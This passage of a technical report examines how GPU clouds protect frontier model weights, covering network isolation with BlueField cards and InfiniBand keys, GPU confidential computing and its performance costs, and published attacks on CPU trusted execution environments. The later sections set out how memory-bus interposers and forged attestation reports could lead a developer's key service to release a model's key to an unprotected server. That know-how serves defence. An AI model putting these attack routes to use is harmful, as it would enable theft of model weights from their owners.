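The software is still changing quickly. NVIDIA released version 2.1 in August 2026, adding support for Lenovo's GB300 racks and the ability to change BMC passwords on unoccupied servers. NVIDIA tested it on 4,500 simulated servers, which is a good test of the automation but not of how real hardware behaves under attack.

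### The back network needs its own locks

A BlueField-3 card controls only the front network. The back network has its own adapters, so its traffic never passes through the card. In many training setups, that traffic includes slices of the weights.

Many back networks use InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys instead of VXLAN. Central management software assigns each server to one or more partitions, and a server can exchange data only with members of its partitions. CoreWeave's reviewers report that the company gives each tenant a different partition key.

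Other keys protect the network's controls. A management key stops a server from changing the settings of a switch or adapter, and another key protects the central records of what is connected to the network. The operator has to set all of these keys correctly, and Nanos and colleagues found providers that had not.

Partition keys keep tenants apart but don't encrypt their traffic, so someone who controls the switches could still read it. Extra features can also weaken the separation. For example, InfiniBand switches can speed up training by doing part of the GPUs' arithmetic, but CoreWeave doesn't allow this on shared networks for its highest-security customers.

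Large racks have a third network, NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside the rack and needs separate partitions if tenants share it. NICo can manage both InfiniBand and NVLink partitions. Some clouds use Ethernet instead of InfiniBand for the back network, and as of April 2026 NVIDIA had deferred tenant isolation there to a "future release" of NICo.

A developer that rents an entire cluster with a physically separate back network shares that network with no other tenants. It may still want partitions, because its employees, contractors and research partners don't all need access to the same model.

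### What BlueField-4 adds

NVIDIA acknowledged at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the traditional design isolates front-network traffic from the tenant but leaves traffic between GPU servers exposed, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

NVIDIA's solution is Astra, a feature of the BlueField-4 card that it announced in January 2026. The card sends rules over direct links to the adapters on the back network, which enforce them, so a tenant can use the adapters but can't control their settings. The back-network traffic doesn't go through the card because the card is far too slow. It handles 0.8 terabits per second, while each server in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks has four back-network connections of 1.6 terabits per second each.

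NVIDIA showed Astra running in a Vera Rubin server at Hot Chips, with the card monitoring traffic on the other adapters. The demonstration didn't include a hostile tenant trying to get around the rules. Astra relies on wiring inside Vera Rubin servers, so a neocloud can't add it to the machines it already has. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU* reported in October 2025 that the card would arrive in Vera Rubin racks in 2026 and in other servers later. CoreWeave describes Astra as something it will use in the future.

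"Scale-In", which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, is mainly a new name for a package of BlueField-4, its software and NVIDIA's Ethernet switches. The package isolates tenants, connects servers to storage and sets up each server before the tenant's software starts. BlueField-3 can already do most of this, though more slowly. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) describes two further announcements, the Open Agent Safety Platform in September and the OpenShell Reference Architecture in October. Both aim to confine AI agents rather than to isolate tenants from one another.

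A neocloud can therefore use BlueField-3's zero-trust mode, InfiniBand keys and NICo now. A developer that plans to rent Vera Rubin racks could require Astra in the contract and test it on delivery.

### Comparing the card with the hyperscaler list

BlueField protects best against other tenants. It protects much less against the cloud's own staff, because they write the card's rules and can usually log in to it. NVIDIA suggests logging in to the card to diagnose faults. A neocloud could leave the login out of its card software, but neither NICo nor CoreWeave's published design does this.

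Unlike the Nitro Controller, the card also doesn't hold the server's CPUs in reset while it checks their firmware. NICo relies on measurements that the server's TPM records during startup, so it can reject an altered server only after the altered code has run.

The table compares BlueField-3 and the software available for it with the six hyperscaler functions, and lists the back network separately. Installing the card is not enough to match any of these functions.

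| Function | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Front network and storage control | Matched only if configured | Zero-trust mode with every restriction on, correct tenant rules, and a clean card for each tenant |
| Back network control | Missing from the card | InfiniBand keys can separate tenants if the operator sets them correctly; Astra needs Vera Rubin servers |
| Verified boot | Missing from the card | Other parts of the server have to stop altered firmware before it runs |
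| Device identity | Matched only if configured | The server's TPM can prove its identity if the operator checks the TPM's signature |
| Key storage | Matched only if configured | The card can encrypt data out of the tenant's reach, but the cloud must supply the key service |
| No administrator login | Missing | NICo and CoreWeave both allow staff to log in, with controls |
| Fleet-wide updates | Matched only if configured | NICo automates updates, but firmware on occupied servers has to wait |

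## Running a model under GPU confidential computing and what it costs

A well-configured network card keeps other tenants away from a model's weights, but the cloud's own staff may still be able to reach the server's memory. GPU confidential computing is meant to block that access. It joins a GPU to the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts the link between them, to provide the isolation that RAND asks for at SL4. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build it into processors that any cloud can buy, so a neocloud gets the same version as a hyperscaler.

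### How the weights get into the GPU

The developer first encrypts the weights and uploads the file. The cloud stores the file but doesn't have the key.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe what happens next on the two GPU generations before NVIDIA's current one, Rubin. NVIDIA leaves many details out of its public documents. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed some of them by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a Hopper GPU. A deployment goes through these steps:

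1. The host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, erases its memory and sets up a firewall that stops the CPU from reading most of that memory.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU creates a key for this machine alone and encrypts its private memory, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
3. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both sides derive session keys from it.
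4. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed attestation report on their firmware, software and settings.
5. The developer checks both reports.
6. If they pass, the developer's key service sends the model's key to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with a session key and places them in a shared area of main memory, the bounce buffer.
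8. The GPU copies the encrypted weights out of the buffer and decrypts them in its own protected memory.

When the virtual machine shuts down, the host resets the GPU, which deletes the session keys and erases its memory.

The fifth step protects the developer from a dishonest host. The host controls the switch for confidential mode, so it could supply a GPU with the mode off or in a debugging version that disables some protections. The GPU's report would reveal either. It contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the developer's software compares with a list of approved values from NVIDIA. The software also follows a chain of certificates from the report back to NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked. A developer can run these checks itself or use NVIDIA's online service.

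The checks only help if the model's key depends on them. NVIDIA's driver refuses to run any work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but users can do this by hand, according to the company's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). A developer in a hurry could therefore mark an unchecked GPU as ready and load the weights onto it.

### Who holds the keys and what the host still sees

| Key | What it does | Who or what holds it |
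|---|---|---|
| Memory key | Encrypts the virtual machine's main memory | The CPU, which never gives it to the hypervisor |
| GPU identity key | Proves that NVIDIA made the GPU | The GPU; NVIDIA burns it into the chip at manufacture |
| Session keys | Encrypt commands and data between CPU and GPU | The driver inside the virtual machine, and the GPU |
| Model key | Decrypts the stored weights | The developer's key service, then also the virtual machine |

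The cloud holds none of these keys. The developer has to trust the chip makers, because NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, certifies its identity and publishes the approved measurements, while Intel or AMD does much the same for the CPU. On a Nitro server, AWS alone fills all these roles. A neocloud with confidential GPUs can therefore offer a protection against its own staff that Nitro alone doesn't provide, provided the chips work as their makers describe.

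Confidential computing also changes the choice between bare metal and virtual machines. Intel's and AMD's TEEs are both virtual machines, so a developer that uses them has to run on the host's hypervisor, but the CPU's encryption should stop that hypervisor from reading the weights.

The host can still see some GPU activity in confidential mode. Without that mode, an administrator can read the GPU's control registers and memory through its link to the CPU. Gu and colleagues tried about four million reads of an H100's registers in each mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of those registers do. The host could also see the unencrypted headers of some commands, estimate from their timing how much data was moving, and tell when the GPU was erasing memory. These signals could show how busy a model is,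 but they don't reveal the weights.

Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 and couldn't inspect the closed-source part of NVIDIA's software that sends model weights to the GPU. Because that part requests the right keys, they infer that it encrypts the weights.

In confidential mode, the host gets less from the baseboard management controller (BMC) than usual because the GPU gives the BMC only basic health information. The GPU also disables the port that engineers use for hardware debugging. The host can still turn the server off or cut its network connection, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a model will keep running.

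### Three generations of GPU

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so the data exchanged between the GPUs that share it must also be protected. NVIDIA's three generations of confidential computing GPUs differ most in how they protect this data.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | One, or eight in a weaker mode | Up to eight | 72 |
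| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Firewalled, not encrypted | Firewalled, probably not encrypted | Protected, but NVIDIA doesn't specify how |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves data between GPUs unencrypted, because NVIDIA wanted to avoid slowing the GPUs down. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*) says that a physical attacker could read this traffic, but would need a rare analyser for NVLink, NVIDIA's own GPU link, and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

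Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA's software took longer to support them. In August 2025 the software still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with full link encryption under a newer driver.

Eight GPUs may still be too few. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have a little under 1.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights fits at one byte per weight but not at two. Rubin's group of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs would remove this limit for most models.

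Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the weights while they sit in the GPU's memory. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that it does. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, says that the main memory, known as HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stays unencrypted. NVIDIA's own documents favour Tinfoil:

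- For the H100, NVIDIA is explicit that this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted".
- The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. The same notes describe the B200, whose memory is inside the package, without mentioning any.
- The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes one design for Hopper and Blackwell, in which the GPU decrypts data as it enters protected memory. One loosely worded line refers to keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but it could equally mean data on its way in or out.

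A developer should assume that the B200's memory is unencrypted, although NVIDIA doesn't say so outright. The firewall stops the host's software from reading the weights there, but someone who opened the package and probed the memory would find them unencrypted. NVIDIA excludes attacks this sophisticated from what confidential mode protects against.

### What serving loses

Khan, Asad and Grunseid measured how confidential mode affects performance on one server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same GPUs, disks and model files to isolate its effect. They assumed that confidential computing is secure and did not test this. All three work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

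The arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), also from a vendor, reports the same for the newer B300, which ran the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting data entering and leaving the GPU.

Part of the slowdown in confidential mode is a fixed delay on each of the many small commands the CPU sends the GPU, because every command goes through an encrypted channel. Khan, Asad and Grunseid found that a command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, a small model needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so the delays added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5, and the server produced a third fewer tokens per second.

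Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of commands once, as a CUDA graph, and submitting the whole series as a single command. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph but only 4% longer with one.

A second problem arises when the GPU returns each new token to the CPU. Normally, the GPU copies the token while it starts on the next one. In confidential mode it has to finish the copy first, so it sits idle. On the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, this reduced a small model's throughput on one GPU by 34% to 39%. Khan, Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background process, which cut the time per token from 8.7 milliseconds to 5.6, about the same as without confidential mode. With this and their other changes, a larger model on one GPU lost less than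 1% in most tests.

The reported losses of 30 to 40% come from these "poorly configured" stacks. That label is a little harsh, since a team that ran the ordinary release with its default settings would get the same result.

When a model runs on several GPUs, each byte the GPUs exchange also adds overhead, because they encrypt everything they send one another. Encryption slowed their links by 10 to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long. Better software can't remove this overhead, but it can arrange the model so that the GPUs exchange less data.

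The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at a time, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The four-GPU version was 94% as fast as the eight-GPU version, so for this model the extra GPUs added encrypted traffic but little speed.

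The loss is much larger when answers are short. GPUs exchange a lot of data at once while reading a prompt, and they have to wait for it. Writing each token of the answer requires only a small exchange, most of which happens while the GPUs are waiting for their own memory anyway. In one series of tests, the loss was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14% for answers of 256. A service that reads a document and answers yes or no would therefore lose much more than one that writes long reports.

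NVIDIA's own test results agree reasonably well with those from Confidential.ai. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its B300 results for a model with 397 billion weights show losses of 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA also has a product to sell, but it published results worse than its headline figure.

### What training loses

Training needs far more communication between GPUs, so the time added per byte matters more. Under confidential computing, a model with 41 billion weights took 13% longer per training step on eight GPUs, and a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights at a time took 11% longer. Khan, Asad and Grunseid put the performance loss at 10 to 13% and attribute all of it to encrypted exchanges between the GPUs.

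Confidential mode slowed the first model more when it was trained with 8-bit numbers, a faster format. Each step took 24% longer. Communication takes up a larger share of each step when the calculations are shorter, but the 18% drop in link speed can't explain the whole slowdown, because it would lengthen a step by only 22% even if the GPUs did nothing except exchange data. Delays on small messages and commands presumably account for some of the rest.

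All of these results come from a single server, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Normally, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network adapter read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to another server. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU.

Khan, Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this route, but their other results suggest it would be slow. The encrypted link between a CPU and one GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network connection can carry 50. If every GPU has its own such connection, as is common in large clusters, confidential mode would leave most of the back network's capacity unused. The 10 to 13% loss is therefore probably a minimum for training across many servers.

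A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network adapter exchange data directly with the protected virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. NVIDIA built support for it into Blackwell, but the CPU, the drivers and the operating system must also support it. Gu and colleagues report that Linux added the first pieces of support in February 2026, and that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still relied on bounce buffers.

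### The price of the lost throughput

A developer renting 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each would pay about $263 million a year. The table applies the measured losses to this bill, counting extra training time as extra GPU rental.

| Use | Loss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serving on several GPUs, well configured | 1.5–3% | $4–8 million |
| Serving, NVIDIA's worst B300 result | 7.5% | $20 million |
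| Serving short answers | 14% | $37 million |
| Serving with unpatched software | 30–40% | $79–105 million |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% | $26–34 million |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% | $63 million |

The cheapest and most expensive ways to serve a model differ in cost by up to $100 million a year, largely because of software problems that a few good engineers could fix. For training, the developer can't avoid most of the cost, at least until hardware features like TDISP are in use.

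Anthropic's June 2026 terms with SpaceX come to $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. At the same percentages, confidential mode would cost Anthropic $225–450 million a year if it used all the GPUs for well-configured serving, or $1.5–2 billion if it used them all for training. A developer might reasonably pay for confidential mode when serving a model but not when training it, which would leave the weights less protected during training.

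The table leaves out some drawbacks. Both benchmarks compared one virtual machine with another, so a developer moving from bare metal may lose a little more performance to the hypervisor. Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Engineers use these counters to find out why a model runs slowly. NVIDIA provides a separate mode in which the counters work, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so engineers would have to tune the software on machines without the real weights. Confidential mode doesn't increase power use, and it takes up only 700 megabytes of memory on each B200.

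### Which clouds offer it

NVIDIA lists eleven clouds that "are adopting" its confidential computing: Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, SpaceXAI, Vultr, IREN, Firmus and GMI Cloud. Most are neoclouds, and several already host frontier developers. But "adopting" could mean anything from a finished service to a plan, and NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs any of them has.

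Google's hosting for Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the clearest example in use among the hyperscalers. NVIDIA also directs customers to Google Cloud's confidential computing service but leaves Google off its list of eleven, so Amazon's absence from that list proves little. Amazon's 2024 plan to link Nitro to Blackwell's encryption is weaker evidence than a running service.

Rubin should suit large models better, and the first racks are running. NVIDIA says CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius have them, but doesn't say whether any of these clouds has turned on confidential mode. A buyer should ask each cloud which GPUs it offers in this mode, how many can work together and whether it has tested them across several servers.

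NVIDIA now markets "Confidential Bare-Metal" to frontier AI developers, but doesn't name one that uses it. The developer gets a whole machine, and operates and verifies it without having to trust the company that provides it. This fits how frontier developers already rent servers better than a confidential virtual machine does.

The closest case is SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. According to NVIDIA, SpaceXAI and the server maker Dell use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on machines at customers' own sites. The developer's weights are then in a building someone else controls, much as they are when it rents from a neocloud. But each installation serves a single business, and a developer could use confidential computing there while running its main clusters without it. NVIDIA names no frontier developer that protects its weights this way on a rented cluster.

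## Judging what confidential computing withstands

A cloud provider that offers confidential mode promises that even its own staff can't read a model's weights. Since October 2025, researchers have published at least six attacks that weaken this promise. All six target the CPU that a confidential GPU depends on.

The confidential virtual machine holds the model's key, so someone who gets inside it has no reason to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that a break in the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. Copying two terabytes of weights may set off an alarm, but an encryption key is typically only 32 bytes long. The cloud already stores the encrypted weights, so a thief on its staff who had the key could copy them slowly, from storage or a backup, and decrypt them elsewhere.

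### Other tenants

Confidential mode protects well against other tenants on the same server. A tenant who broke out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor would have no more access than a dishonest administrator, and would still need a flaw in the processor to read anyone else's memory.

Blackwell gives tenants something new to share, the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. On a B300 server, the host can divide the eight GPUs into groups and rent them to different customers, but every group uses the same switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that a tenant can verify its CPU and GPUs, but not the host software that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has programmed. NVLink encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable. A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share the switches.

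Confidential mode doesn't protect a developer from flaws in its own software. An outsider who breaks into the program that serves the model, or steals an engineer's login, is already inside the protected machine. The network rules that keep other tenants away from the server are as necessary as before.

### The host's administrators

In confidential mode, an administrator can see little more than encrypted data. To read the weights, the administrator needs to exploit a flaw in the CPU's trusted execution environment, which is called SEV-SNP on AMD's processors and TDX on Intel's.

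Two flaws in SEV-SNP became public in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The Mior attack, from ETH Zurich, corrupts the table in which the processor records who may use each part of memory. This let the researchers read and change a protected machine's memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious virtual machine produce an attestation report that described a harmless one.

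Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card. It doesn't require opening the server, and *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, calls the attack "software-only". The researchers tested it on a single AMD processor, an EPYC 9135, after modifying the BIOS. The test is fair because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS. Because the attack needs altered firmware, a cloud could stop a lone administrator from using it by ensuring that no single person can install such firmware.

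Skyfall, an attack developed at ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of only the hypervisor. It recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache when a virtual machine fails to start. On their website, *SKYFALL*, the researchers attribute the leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for an older group of flaws, which became public in July 2025. They recovered a disk-encryption key, the same kind of secret as the key to a model's weights. The result is less realistic than Mior's because they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed, but they say a real attacker could reach the same moment with an existing technique.

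These are the latest in a long series. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers since 2022 on flaws in AMD's confidential virtual machines and four on Intel's. The chip makers can usually fix such flaws with new firmware, so a developer's protection against administrators depends heavily on how soon the cloud installs it.

### Someone who can open the server

Firmware can't fix the attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between the CPU and its memory modules. The attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket. The board can record or interfere with the encrypted data passing through it.

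The table lists the four published bus attacks together with Mior and Skyfall. SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program, matters here because Intel also uses it to sign TDX's attestation reports. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and current GPU servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Effect on GPU attestation |
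|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical, plus host software | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | None shown |
| WireTap (October 2025) | SGX, DDR4 | Physical, plus host software | Up to $1,000 | Protected data, deduced from its encrypted form | None shown |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Defeated |
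| DDRop (September 2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One short visit, plus host software | $159 in parts | On TDX, another machine's memory and a forged report | Forges the CPU's report, on which the GPU check relies |
| Mior (November 2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | Memory read and changed; a forged report | Forges the CPU's report, on which the GPU check relies |
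| Skyfall (November 2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | Processor state and a disk-encryption key | None shown |

Two teams developed Battering RAM and WireTap independently and published them within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. WireTap only reads traffic on the bus, while Battering RAM can also redirect protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the cost of that attack at under €50. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the two attacks at between $50 and $1,000.

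Both attacks worked only on DDR4, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that cheap equipment can also monitor the faster DDR5 memory bus in newer servers. They did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand instruments, whereas earlier research had put the cost of monitoring a memory bus at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

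TEE.fail works because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can learn to recognise particular values without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's earlier SGX, on PC processors, didn't have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger design so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

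DDRop exploits a different omission. The processor can check that a piece of memory is properly encrypted but not that it is the latest version, so the interposer can silently discard an update and leave the old data in place. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a watchful operator could notice. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker does everything else through software.

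Intel offers a stricter setting for TDX, called cryptographic integrity, that blocks part of the DDRop attack. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read another virtual machine's memory only under the default setting. A developer should insist on the stricter setting, but DDRop can forge an attestation report under either one.

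Most of these demonstrations recovered keys or test data, not AI models. One exception is HyperTheft, from 2024, which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

The GPU itself is much harder to attack physically because, as Gu and colleagues note, opening its package to probe the memory is likely to destroy the chip. But a thief who can get the key from an ordinary memory socket doesn't need to attack the GPU.

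RAND's SL1 amateur could buy the equipment for any of these attacks with a $1,000 budget, but would lack the necessary access. TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access to the server and control of its software, so the attacker has to be a technician who is also an administrator, a technician with a stolen password, or two people working together. A crime syndicate with SL3's budget of $1 million could plausibly recruit such people. A cloud could therefore install confidential computing, which RAND doesn't require until SL4, and still lose the weights to an SL3 attacker.

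### Passing the GPU check without a protected GPU

The most serious result in TEE.fail for model weights concerns attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report claiming that any software, on any computer, was running under TDX's protection.

They then presented an authentic NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different machine as their own, so they didn't need to break the GPU or extract its keys. The report proved that a protected GPU existed somewhere, and the forged CPU report hid that it wasn't in this server. They ran two applications this way without any hardware protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications used dstack, a software kit from Phala, so the result doesn't prove that every key service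 would accept the same pair of reports.

An attacker can therefore get around guards who keep people from opening the cloud's machines. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and give the key to an accomplice on the cloud's staff. The accomplice could use it to make an unprotected server look protected, and the developer's key service would send the model's key to that server.

A fairly cheap remedy is the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues describe, which lets a customer accept reports only from specific CPUs in known, secure places. Several blockchain projects are already adopting such lists. A neocloud could supply one when it hands over a cluster, and the developer's key service could refuse reports from any other processor. The attacker would then need to reach one of the listed machines.

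Other research also suggests that attestation can verify what a machine runs without verifying where it is. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption commonly used on the internet. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A developer's key service that uses the same protocol could have the same flaw.

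### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute the bus attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel doesn't claim its products stop them. Intel has also told the TEE.fail team that new microcode can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because it also considers these attacks out of scope. But Mior falls within AMD's threat model (its list of the attackers a product should resist), and AMD is fixing it.

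The vendors have a good case. They published these limits before the attacks, and stronger encryption for a terabyte of memory would probably slow it down. A bank that runs confidential computing in its own building has no reason to worry about the limits, because it employs the guards and the attackers it fears are outside.

A developer that rents from a cloud, by contrast, counts the host among the attackers it wants to keep out, and the host controls the building. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. The exclusion partly undoes that separation. The developer no longer has to trust everyone with an administrator's password, but it still has to trust anyone who can unlock the rack, and the host decides who can.

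NVIDIA's confidential mode makes different assumptions about physical attackers for different parts of the server. According to Gu and colleagues, it accounts for an attacker who monitors the encrypted link between CPU and GPU or pulls a GPU out of its slot. But the decrypted weights pass through the server's memory modules on their way to the GPU, and those modules have only the weaker protection that Intel and AMD provide.

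Physical protection can target specific attacks. Installing an interposer, for example, requires removing a memory module, which in practice means shutting the server down. The developer's key service has to release the model's key again after every restart, so it can withhold the key until the host has explained the shutdown and someone has looked inside the server. Large clusters have hardware faults all the time, so this check works only if the host records every repair and the developer reads the records.

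These precautions don't catch a board that was in the server from the start. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery among the likely routes of attack, along with dishonest technicians and governments that compel a host to grant access. Inspecting servers before first use guards against tampering during delivery. The host's own guards are little help against a government with legal power over the host.

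### What SL5 would require of the chip

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. Its March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, would require the accelerator (the GPU or other AI chip) to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. The table compares the draft's requirements with what Blackwell provides.

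| Feature | What the draft requires | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | An identity set at manufacture, protected key storage and signed reports | Has its own identity key and signs its own reports |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator shuts the host out, and the host can't override it | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted links | Hardware encryption for all data between accelerators | Encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs |
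| Tamper protection | Covers every place where data is unencrypted, including the computing cores | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Execution checks | Only signed code runs, including each part of the model's own software | Checks its firmware, but relies on the CPU's TEE to verify other code |

The draft calls Blackwell's dependence on the CPU a shortfall. DDRop and Mior, two attacks from the following autumn, support this judgment because both break the CPU's protection but not the GPU's. Under the draft's design, the developer would send the weights encrypted and only the accelerator would decrypt them, so an interposer on the server's memory would record nothing useful.

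Even with signed code, a hostile host might leak the weights by running several approved operations in an unusual order. The draft says current chips have no defence against this and suggests two approaches. One is that of Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, in which the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations and the customer doesn't have to trust the CPU. Alternatively, a developer could merge its model's operations into a few larger programs and verify that they can't leak the weights, alone or together. This requires no help from the chip maker but a lot of work from the developer.

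No cloud can order such a chip today. The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but warns that security features take years to develop and must be in the design before a chip goes to manufacture. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive, and proposes that agencies license or release more of it. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation, which rules out hyperscalers' facilities as well as neoclouds'.

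The draft also fills some of the gap with staffing rules and physical security. It requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works near the protected machines. Critical parts must be physically inspected, and the draft suggests X-rays as one method. It also requires shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. A neocloud could buy all of these without waiting for a new GPU.

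### The same flaws in every cloud

Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy many of the same processors, so an interposer that defeats TDX in a neocloud's server will also defeat it in a hyperscaler's. Buying standard chips therefore doesn't expose a neocloud to extra flaws. Any difference in risk comes from how easily an attacker can exploit the flaws and how long they remain.

Hyperscalers are better protected against attacks that require access to the host's software, as TEE.fail, DDRop, Mior and Skyfall all do. AWS has designed Nitro so that its staff can't log in to a server at all. Google's hosting for Apple combines a similar ban with Intel's and NVIDIA's encryption, so an attacker has to defeat both. Neoclouds that let administrators log in give an insider half of what these attacks need, even if they keep good records of the logins.

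Hyperscalers and neoclouds are more evenly matched in preventing physical attacks. Google's memory encryption protects the data on a memory module that a thief freezes and carries off, but deterministic encryption wouldn't stop an interposer, so Google presumably relies on locked rooms too. A neocloud can pay for equally good locks, cameras and inspections. If it rents its building, it also has to control the access of the landlord's technicians.

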